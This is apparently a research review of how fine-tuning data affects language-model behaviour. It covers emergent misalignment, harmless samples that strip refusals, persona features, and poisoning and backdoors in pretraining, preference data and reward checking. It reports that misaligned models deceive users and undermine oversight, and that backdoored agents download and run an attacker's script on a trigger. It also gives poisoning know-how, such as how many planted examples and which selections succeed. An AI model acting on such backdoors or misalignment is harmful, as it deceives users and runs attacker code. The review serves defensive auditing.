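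A ranking from one small Qwen model also helped Llama and Olmo models, but rankings of bad career advice transferred poorly. This is probably because different models' rankings match more closely on broad differences within a varied dataset than on fine differences among thousands of similar pieces of bad advice.

Removing more data helped only up to a point. For the small Llama model, the attack's success rate fell from 35.0% after removing 5% of the examples to 33.7% after 10% and 30.3% after 20%, then rose to 39.0% after 40%. This is probably because the filter also removes safety training. Even at 20%, it discarded about 40% of the examples in two safety datasets, including plain refusals of harmful requests. An auditor who tested only the 40% cut would have concluded that the ranking was useless.

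Reddy and colleagues looked for patterns in what the filter removed. In one mathematics dataset, error messages from failed Python code were 1.7 times as common among the removed examples as among the rest. They stress that this is only a correlation. Testing for a causal link would require removing only the examples with these error messages and training again.

### When removal changes nothing

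Filtering worked no better than random removal for most of the ordinary habits that Rosser and Lee tested, though they had expected it to work on these too. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples from its SFT data and chose seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

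Removing examples sometimes failed to change the model's behavior. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with a word like "feelings", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers with bold type. When the researchers trained the model on coding problems alone, it still leaned liberal and presented both sides.

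Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits before SFT. Olmo 3's intermediate training stage uses 100 billion tokens, including data from Tulu 3, and fine-tuning may just bring out an assistant character that the model already has. Filtering was somewhat more effective when training started from a checkpoint before that stage. A retraining test can only detect the influence of data from the stages that the auditor repeats.

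Refusal was the exception. Removing the top-ranked examples reduced it. Training on coding problems alone did not produce it, but adding the top-ranked examples to them did. The successful tests on OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 also measured responses to harmful requests. There is much less evidence that political stances or ways of giving advice depend on a removable set of fine-tuning examples.

However, the experiment used just 1% of the SFT data and trained only add-on parameters. The resulting model gave usable assistant answers about half the time, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3 model. Filtering might work better in a full training run.

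### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Removal can also fail because something other than the text of the examples carries the trait. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, fine-tuned teachers on narrow sets of harmful responses, such as bad medical advice. The students started from the same models as the teachers, but without the harmful fine-tuning. In one method, each student wrote its own responses to ordinary prompts. The teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token, and training moved the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

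The researchers then repeated the training with a filter. A judge model checked every response before the student learned from it and discarded the 15–20% that were incoherent or not clearly aligned. The table shows the share of misaligned answers after training.

| Student | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

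The filter made almost no difference. The students had written all the responses themselves, and the remaining ones looked fine, but the teacher's probabilities still pushed the students towards the teacher's behaviour on every token. Askin and colleagues cite a similar result from reinforcement learning, where discarding the episodes in which a model cheated did not prevent misalignment.

Conversely, text that looks harmful can pass on very little misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a search for web documents linked to a model's internal features for misaligned characters. The researchers turned the most promising documents into up to 1,000 prompts and responses, keeping the original tone and meaning, and fine-tuned two Gemma models on them. At most 4.6% of the models' answers were misaligned.

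In distillation, the teacher doesn't have to be the model that wrote the training text, so Askin and colleagues could vary one and hold the other fixed. They took two Qwen3 teachers, one misaligned on medical tutoring and the other on sports summaries, and trained students with each teacher on responses written by either one.

| Teacher | Responses from the medical model | Responses from the sports model |
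|---|---|---|
| Medical tutoring | 52.8% | 51.7% |
| Sports summaries | 12.8% | 16.4% |

The student's misalignment depended almost entirely on the teacher, though the data affected how much of it the student picked up. Llama students trained on varied prompts averaged 67.2% misalignment, while those trained on mathematics problems averaged 24.5%, even though the mathematics set had more than six times as many examples. Teachers that had not been made misaligned could also repair misaligned students, even when the training text was harmful. An auditor of a distilled model therefore needs to know which teacher supplied the probabilities, because the same responses can make a student better or worse.

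## How small a set can change a model's conduct

Removing examples shows which ones a model needed. Researchers test how few can change a model's conduct by fine-tuning a finished model on a small set, then testing it on subjects the set doesn't cover.

### Harmless examples that weaken refusals

In 2023, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, which turned it into a usable assistant called LIMA. They suggested that alignment mostly teaches a model which style and format to use. The same year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning safety-trained models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers made them comply with many other harmful requests. Even fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data weakened their refusals somewhat.

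Later experiments found that ordinary examples differ greatly in how much they weaken refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) removed visibly harmful examples from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. From the rest, they chose 100 that resembled harmful examples in their gradients or in the model's internal activations. In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose 100 statistical outliers instead. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta.

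The first two results columns show the share of 520 harmful requests that the model fully answered in He and colleagues' tests, using the better of their two selection methods. The last two show the average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, of its answers to 330 requests in Guan and colleagues' tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Answered, Alpaca | Answered, Dolly | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly |
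|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 100 selected examples | 71.0% | 53.3% | 3.47 | 3.71 |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% | 1.38 | 1.61 |

Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the 520 requests and had a harmfulness score of 1.18. After training on 100 openly harmful examples, it answered 65.8% of them and scored 3.55, so the selected harmless examples did about as much damage. They also did more damage than the full datasets they came from, probably because the other examples diluted their effect. In the experiments by He and colleagues, the full-dataset runs also used larger batches and one pass instead of five. The selected examples, many of which were lists or mathematics problems, contained nothing for a content filter to flag.

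Guan and colleagues cite earlier research that may explain why so few examples are enough. It found that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. If a refusal depends on opening with words like "I cannot", a little training that changes how the model begins its answers can remove it. Removing refusals took He and colleagues only 25 training steps. Refusals may therefore be unusually easy to change, and these experiments don't show that 100 examples could change a model's political stances or its advice.

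### Bad answers on one subject

An emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless questions, whereas a model with weakened refusals complies with harmful requests. The two changes can occur separately. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice often gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but that the fine-tuning had no strong effect on its responses to a standard set of harmful requests.

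Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that Betley's team picked after seeing results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions that the team had chosen in advance.

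*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects, with 6,000 examples for each subject. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice, which a reviewer would find harder to spot, had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice.

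### How much bad data it takes

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad answers in a training set of 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers (1,500) were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the data (4,500 examples). Prompt format may account for some of this difference, since health questions ask for advice, as many of the test questions do, while coding requests look quite different. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that reformatting training prompts without changing their content can greatly alter how strongly misalignment emerges.

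Smaller sets can change a model's conduct when they aren't diluted with other data, as with the 295 examples of bad career advice that misaligned an Olmo 3 model. But standard questions can miss the effect of a diluted set. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. The rate rose to 25.0% when the researchers told the model to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With the same instruction, the rate was still 22.3% when the mixture was 20% insecure code, and some misalignment remained when it was 5%.

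Wang and colleagues may have seen misalignment without such a cue because their good and bad answers dealt with the same kinds of request, so nothing in a prompt indicated which kind of answer to give. In the other mixture, the model could learn to behave badly only when a prompt looked like code. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o answered ordinary questions normally, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. An auditor who measures dose therefore needs test prompts that resemble the suspect data as well as unrelated ones.

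The effect of a given number of examples also depends heavily on the learning rate and the length of training. Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on 5,400 examples of insecure code in batches of 128. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1, a model with 671 billion parameters, had learned 93% of the coding task after eight steps, or 1,024 examples, with no significant misalignment. Misalignment appeared later in the same pass through the data. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its default removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept nearly all of the coding behaviour. Stopping early did not work for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned before they had learned most of the task.

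Broad misalignment that appears late in training may come from the same process that produced the narrow trait earlier. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports experiments on five models in which the rate of a trait within the training subject often predicted its rate elsewhere. The relationship was a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts each rate to the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If the line has a slope of 1 and the outside rate lies 3.5 standard deviations lower, a model that shows the trait 50% of the time within the subject shows it 0.02% of the time elsewhere. When the rate within the subject reaches 93%, the outside rate is 2%, and at 99.9% it is 34%. In this example, most of the broad change happens during the last few percentage points of apparent progress on the narrow task.

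### Differences between models

Some models are much easier to change than others. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code consistently misaligned only two of 12 open models, both with over 200 billion parameters. Training on medical advice misaligned all 12, with stronger effects in larger models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size among eight models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. The two results may be compatible, since the strongest effects of insecure code appeared only above 70 billion parameters.

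Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible rate. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. These low averages are not enough to conclude that new models resist small sets, because Gemma 4 still shifted by 0.425 on deception, and the add-on parameters used for training left much of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture untouched.

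Training data do not have to be harmful to change a model's conduct. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on odd but harmless material. After training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned, and after training on toilet humour, 4.52% were. These effects are small, and such figures depend heavily on scoring. When the team changed the judge and the handling of borderline scores, the misalignment rate for the same answers rose from 3.7% to 12.9%.

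### Reversing the change

A small set of good examples can apparently undo emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Misaligned answers almost disappeared within 35 steps of four examples each, and according to the paper's summary, 200 examples suppressed them fully. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned after 35 steps. But on a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

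Rao and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, risky advice misaligned the model again, and they concluded that the rapid recovery had also depended largely on length. Anyone who reports a quick repair should therefore check whether the good and bad examples differ in more than their content.

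Dubiński and colleagues give a stronger reason to doubt that such repairs are complete. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but could still give misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues. Two hundred examples may be enough to keep the behaviour out of answers to ordinary questions without reliably removing it.

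Reversing the training data does not necessarily restore a model's earlier behavior. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Llama 3.1 to be unsafe and then to be safe again. The safety training did not undo the unsafe training, even when it used the same pairs with the preferred and rejected responses swapped. When the safety training used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the model's unsafety score fell from 0.74 to 0.63 in the first round but settled at around 0.77 in later rounds.

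### Selecting a character or installing one

A few thousand bad answers about cars can change what a model says about money or power, possibly because they select a character the model already knows. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a helpful one to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that kind of character, along with its other habits.

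The alternative is that training installs something new, such as a behaviour or a link between behaviours that the model did not have before.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for selection inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into features, each active on only a small share of text. They trained it on activations from pretraining text, then compared how active each feature was before and after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on bad data. Of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 that had risen most and added each one to the original model's activations. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment.

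The strongest feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Several others tracked sarcasm or satirical bad advice. Adding the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero.

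Misalignment also emerged in reinforcement learning when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it carries far less information than a written response. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that training drew on something already in the model.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines where these features originate. It reports that directions for character traits, taken from early pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, could still steer the finished model. Later training mostly changed how strongly the traits appeared, and DPO suppressed them most.

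*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* covers four other open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated such features. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking commentary on many subjects.

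Training on lightly rewritten versions of these documents had misaligned models very little. But when a language model wrote 1,000 new prompts and responses based on the documents, and Gemma 3 was trained on them, up to 10.4% of its answers were misaligned. The figure was 4.0% when the same procedure used randomly chosen documents. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the question-and-answer format or the style of machine-written text. One interpretation in the paper is that the examples attach an existing character to the assistant's role.

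This evidence is limited because the web documents come from a substitute corpus, since the real pretraining data are secret, and a document that activates a feature may not have created it. The method also favours finding selection of existing features, because it measures changes in features that the autoencoder already represents and would probably miss a new one.

Two experiments show that fine-tuning can also install traits and links between behaviours. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants picked up traits from characters in synthetic stories. Some were arbitrary quirks unlikely to belong to any character from pretraining, such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated trigger. In *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), models first went through training meant to link two behaviours, which left both at or near zero. Training these models on 1,000 examples of one behaviour then increased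 both. Without the earlier stage, only the behaviour in the examples increased. A small set can therefore have broad effects because of a link that earlier fine-tuning created.

Schreiber and Goldstein offer a third account, in which fine-tuning wears away existing alignment. Their models tended to deteriorate more if they were better aligned at the start (a correlation of −0.60). But Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the normal version, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

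### What each explanation predicts about durability

If a small set of examples only selects a character the model already has, the change should be easy to reverse, even with good examples on an unrelated subject. The harmful behaviour should also be easy to bring back, because that character is still in the model. If the set instead installs a new behaviour, unrelated data should have more trouble changing it. Once training had really removed the behaviour, the model should need about as many examples to relearn it as it did at first.

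GPT-4o recovered after training on health advice, which fits the selection explanation because that advice had nothing to do with code. But the model still wrote more insecure code than one repaired with secure code. The health advice suppressed the broader malicious character but left more of the insecure coding habit. Some cues still triggered the malicious character after 10,000 good examples, which also suggests a mixture of the two explanations. The character probably came from pretraining, while its link to Python formatting came from fine-tuning.

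If a small set of training examples makes a model helpful by selecting a helpful character, another small set may select a different one. Researchers could directly test how durable good values are by misaligning a model, repairing it, and counting how many bad examples it takes to misalign it again. If it took fewer than the first time, that would show the repair had not fully removed the misalignment.

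### Damage to the test models

Critics object that fine-tuning on thousands of narrow examples can cause broad damage to a model. Gupta and colleagues note that such training can make a model forget earlier skills or safety training without giving it a new character. Misaligned answers from a damaged model would be poor evidence about normal training.

In the tests by Domingues and colleagues, the share of coherent answers fell on average in all eight models, by as much as 26.5 percentage points. General ability fell by more than five points in two models. One of the two was Ministral, the most misaligned model, so part of its misalignment score may reflect lost ability. But Llama 3.3 70B had the second-largest shift in behaviour and lost only 1.7 points of general ability.

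Leaving incoherent answers out of the count can raise the misalignment rate, but by far too little to explain the largest shifts. If five of 100 answers are misaligned and fine-tuning makes 27 of the others incoherent, the rate rises from 5% to 5/73, or 6.8%, without any new misaligned answers.

As a control, Domingues and colleagues also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, with the same settings, and the models' behaviour barely changed. Fine-tuning itself therefore did not cause the misbehaviour, although bad answers might still do more general damage than good ones. However, the model trained on poisonous fish recipes scored as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, yet still misbehaved when prompts mentioned the sea.

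General damage to the model also can't explain why, in the experiments on refusals, training on outliers from Alpaca reduced safety far more than training on random examples. When Guan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the outliers, its score on a general conversation test fell from 5.40 to 3.85. Training on random examples lowered the score further, to 3.61, but left the model about as safe as before.

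A stronger objection to small-set experiments concerns the kind of data they use. Published cases of emergent misalignment from supervised fine-tuning have relied on machine-written examples, and in most cases all the examples were bad. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. They also found that a model that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks deceived users and undermined oversight more often, though it was not broadly misaligned. Small-set experiments are therefore better evidence of what a model can learn from a few examples than of how often it learns such things in ordinary training.

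## What concentration means for poisoning

An attacker who plants training examples usually controls only a tiny share of the data. When some examples carry more weight than others, the planted ones can make up a much larger share of the update.

### How much weight planted examples can gain

Suppose a developer weights 10,000 examples by exp(A/β), where the advantages A are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, and σ/β is 2. Suppose also that an attacker planted ten of the examples, each with an advantage three standard deviations above the mean. Each planted example then has a weight of exp(3 × 2), or about 403, while the others average exp(2²/2), or about 7.4. The ten planted examples are 0.1% of the data but hold 5.2% of the total weight, as much as about 546 average examples.

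If the developer caps the weights at 20, the ten have a total weight of 200 and the others average 3.6. The planted share falls to about 0.5%.

These figures assume that the reward signal scores the planted examples highly. The table shows how the ten examples' share changes when it doesn't.

| Advantage of the planted examples | Share without a cap | Share with a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below the mean | 0.002% | 0.004% |
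| At the mean | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1 above | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 above | 5.2% | 0.55% |
| 4 above | 29% | 0.55% |

Exponential weights therefore give some protection against planted examples that get low scores from the reward model. A reward model trained to score harmless answers highly should give a blatantly harmful one a low score, but a fluent, helpful answer with a political slant might score well. The protection also fails if the attacker has influenced the reward model. Planted examples with high scores would not stand out, because about 13 of the ordinary examples would score more than three standard deviations above the mean by chance.

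In DPO, a planted pair gets more weight when it contradicts what the model has learned, so it doesn't need a high score from a reward model. If about 10,000 ordinary pairs each have a weight of 0.1 and ten planted pairs each have a weight of 0.9, the planted pairs hold 0.9% of the total weight.

### The 250-document result

Weight shares do not show how many planted examples it takes to change a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured this for pretraining in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in sizes of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

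The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each dataset to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The model was meant to write gibberish after a certain phrase and behave normally otherwise. A hundred documents were too few to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one.

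The team also resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted examples meant to teach it to switch from English to German. These examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success depended mainly on how many of them the model had seen. Packing many into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps to learn the behaviour.

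Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests when three trigger words followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many planted examples they needed. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, success passed 80% with 50 to 90 planted examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered more, since dividing it by 16 raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

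### Why the number can matter more than the percentage

Only the planted examples contain the trigger, so ordinary examples barely affect how the model responds to it. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, each planted example shifts the model by about the same amount whether the dataset has a thousand other examples or a hundred thousand. The additional examples mostly shift it in unrelated directions.

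*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) derives a formula for this in a simplified mathematical setting. The number of preference pairs that an attacker must add to produce a chosen model is

pull of the existing data against that model ÷ largest pull of a single added pair

rounded up. For a trigger that appears nowhere else, the top of the fraction is small and stays small as the dataset grows. For a value that the existing data already cover, it grows with the data. Suppose 10,000 pairs concern immigration, and 6,000 of them favour one stance. An attacker needs over 2,000 extra pairs to reverse the majority. If the dataset is ten times larger with the same split, the attacker needs over 20,000. The percentage is what stays constant here.

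The fine-tuning experiments leave this question open. Souly and colleagues always included as many refusals of harmful requests as planted examples, and they varied the number of harmless instructions. They did not test whether more refusals would raise the number of planted examples needed. They also note that they studied a narrow set of behaviours and that more complex ones may take more data.

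Experiments without a trigger suggest that changing broad values takes far more poisoned data. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reversed labels in 42,537 preference pairs about harmlessness and trained models on them with DPO. Without a trigger, they had to reverse a carefully chosen 25% of the pairs to do as much damage as reversing a random 50%, and a random 50% reversal leaves the labels with no information on average. OpenAI's results from training on mixtures of right and wrong health advice are consistent with this, since mild misalignment appeared only once a quarter of the answers were wrong.

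A model's values are probably easier to poison on subjects that few training examples cover. If only three of 10,000 examples concern sleeping-pill doses, there are almost no clean examples to counteract ten planted ones on that subject, much as when planted examples contain a trigger that clean examples rarely include.

A trigger can also be much broader than a phrase, such as a dialect with millions of speakers. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small Llama models on about 4,000 ordinary examples plus some that paired prompts in African American English with toxic, stereotyped answers. About 40 of these planted examples, or about 1% of the data, made the 1-billion-parameter model markedly more toxic towards prompts in that dialect, with little change for standard English. An auditor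 who tested only in standard English would miss the problem.

### Poisoned preference data

Pathmanathan and colleagues also tested a trigger, and compared pairs chosen at random with pairs chosen for their influence, meaning those that DPO weights heavily once their labels are reversed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for five passes through the data, and GPT-4 rated how harmful its answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the ratings when the trigger was present.

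| Pairs poisoned | Chosen at random | Chosen by influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

About 212 influential pairs (0.5%) had as much effect as 1,700 random ones (4%). The results for random pairs are noisy, since 5% scored lower than 4%. The attacker also needs to know a good deal about the model, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, two other models of about the same size.

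Choosing examples one at a time still understates the worst case. *Pick Your Poison* (Muhamed, Diab and colleagues, 2026) tested three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, keeping the clean data, the trigger and the number of planted examples fixed and changing only which examples were planted. The attack success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Sets found by testing whole combinations succeeded 30 percentage points more often, on average, than the best sets chosen by influence scores, which ignore how examples duplicate or reinforce each other. A developer who plants one random set and sees no effect has therefore learned little about what a determined attacker could do with the same number of examples.

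Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model seems harder to poison than DPO. *GREAT* (2025) reports that earlier attacks on reward models and RLHF needed 1–5% of the data. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite a minimum of 4% for backdoors in proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and note that choosing pairs by their reward gap did not help those attacks. They suspect that PPO is more robust because training has two stages.

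Poisoning remains a risk when automatic answer checking replaces the reward model. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that 200 planted samples were enough to install a backdoor that weakens a model's safety training, whatever the size of the dataset. The attacker altered only the prompts and left the checker alone. This constant number applies to a behaviour with a trigger, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

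The choice of trigger may matter less than these experiments suggest. *PoisonBench* (2024) tests poisoned preference data with DPO and several related losses, including rDPO. According to Abbas and colleagues, its backdoored models often responded to variations of the trigger that were not in their training data.

### Feedback from ordinary users

Developers also train models on ratings from their users, who can't write the model's responses or edit the dataset. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user could still change a model for everyone by prompting it and rating its answers. They trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly with KTO, which learns from individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between pairs of answers.

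After training on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. It also preferred insecure code 53% of the time. For fake financial news, the effect became statistically significant at 100 malicious ratings. Even when those 100 were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false claim 73% of the time, compared with 34% before training. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

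When the model had to answer in its own words, it still wrote the insecure code in 60% of its solutions. The effect on false facts was much weaker, and the model gave them only when there were very many malicious ratings. With 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, 16% of its answers contained false facts. Hillel and colleagues describe the results under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but their DPO figures are far lower, at 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open questions.

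The difference between code and invented facts may depend on what the model already does. Insecure code is common in pretraining data, and ratings can strengthen a habit more easily than create a belief. Hillel and colleagues did not test values, which could behave like either. Users' ratings might readily strengthen flattery, which models already show, but less easily give a model a political stance that it almost never expresses.

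### Whether later training removes the effect

Souly and colleagues found that later training on clean data weakened their backdoors. When all the planted examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 ordinary examples afterwards brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Examples that directly opposed the behaviour worked much faster. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 German questions with English answers cut the rate of unwanted switches into German to below 30%, though not to zero.

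A low success rate after clean training does not prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, planted a backdoor during SFT that made models comply with harmful requests. They corrupted 90 of the 4,500 refusals in a set of 24,500 examples, which gave the backdoor a success rate above 90%. Clean DPO or PPO then reduced that rate to nearly zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters.

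But the backdoor came back when the researchers also poisoned a little of the preference data. For the smallest model, combining about 22 corrupted refusals with 1% of reversed preference pairs gave a success rate near 100%. Poisoning the preference data alone required 2% to reach that rate. With PPO, reversing 5% of the reward model's pairs had no meaningful effect unless the SFT data were poisoned too. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore pass both and still release a compromised model.

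Some backdoors survive full post-training on clean data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained three models on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% came from planted documents. They then used SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks on the command line. The planted behaviour was to download and run an attacker's script when a trigger appeared. The table shows how often the script was run in at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt.

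| Parameters | Trigger: file paths containing a company's name | Trigger: a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the models almost never ran the script, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but have not tested them.

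A backdoor needed many more documents to survive post-training than Souly and colleagues needed to install one. In the rare-string test, 0.1% of the data was about 500,000 documents. In a single run with only 2,500, the largest model ran the script on 1.4% of prompts. The behaviours and measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but 250 documents may well be enough to install a backdoor and too few for it to survive post-training.

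Clean post-training probably removes a planted behaviour best when it covers that behaviour. Safety data directly train the model against complying with harmful requests, whereas training in command-line use doesn't address a particular file path. By the same reasoning, a planted slant on a subject that later training never covers could last. Hu and colleagues leave open whether anything less fixed than a memorised command would persist as well, and values are much less fixed.

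### Assessing exposure

An assessment starts with a list of everyone who can write, rate or select training data. For pretraining, the list may include anyone who can post a comment. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as a way to insert text at scale. Much web text never reaches a model, so the paper also presents HALFLIFE, an analysis that estimates whether inserted text survives crawling and filtering. For later stages, the list should cover contractors, the creators of public datasets, and users whose prompts or ratings enter training.

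The developer should then work out the largest share of the weight that one contributor could gain. Adding up the logged weights by contributor gives each one's share in a past run, but an attacker may gain a larger share in the next. In the earlier example with σ/β = 2, a contributor who supplies 200 of the 10,000 examples has 2% of the data. If all 200 score three standard deviations above the mean, they receive 53% of the weight. Capping each example's weight at 20 limits their share to about 10%, however high they score.

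The same calculation is worth repeating for each sensitive subject, because a contributor who wrote 2% of the whole dataset may have written half the examples on one subject. One person can also use many accounts, so how well a per-account limit works depends on the checks on who opens accounts.

Finally, a developer can plant harmless examples and check whether attribution finds them. A method that finds openly harmful text may still miss them. Li and colleagues, whose method combines activations with their gradients, tested several methods on both kinds of data in three models. A score of 1 means that a method ranked every planted example above every clean one.

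| Method | Openly harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.09–0.22 | 0.04–0.06 |
| LESS | 0.59–0.73 | 0.05–0.11 |
| Activations with gradients | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LESS was fairly good at finding harmful text but almost useless for finding backdoors. Even the best attribution method starts from a bad answer, so it can trace a backdoor only after the developer has seen it triggered, and it can't be used to discover an unknown trigger.

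Filters that don't require knowing the trigger have done poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three, based on unusual activations, gradient clusters and high loss, and all missed most of the poisoned pairs. Removing the 10% of pairs with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the influential poisoned pairs but few of the randomly chosen ones.

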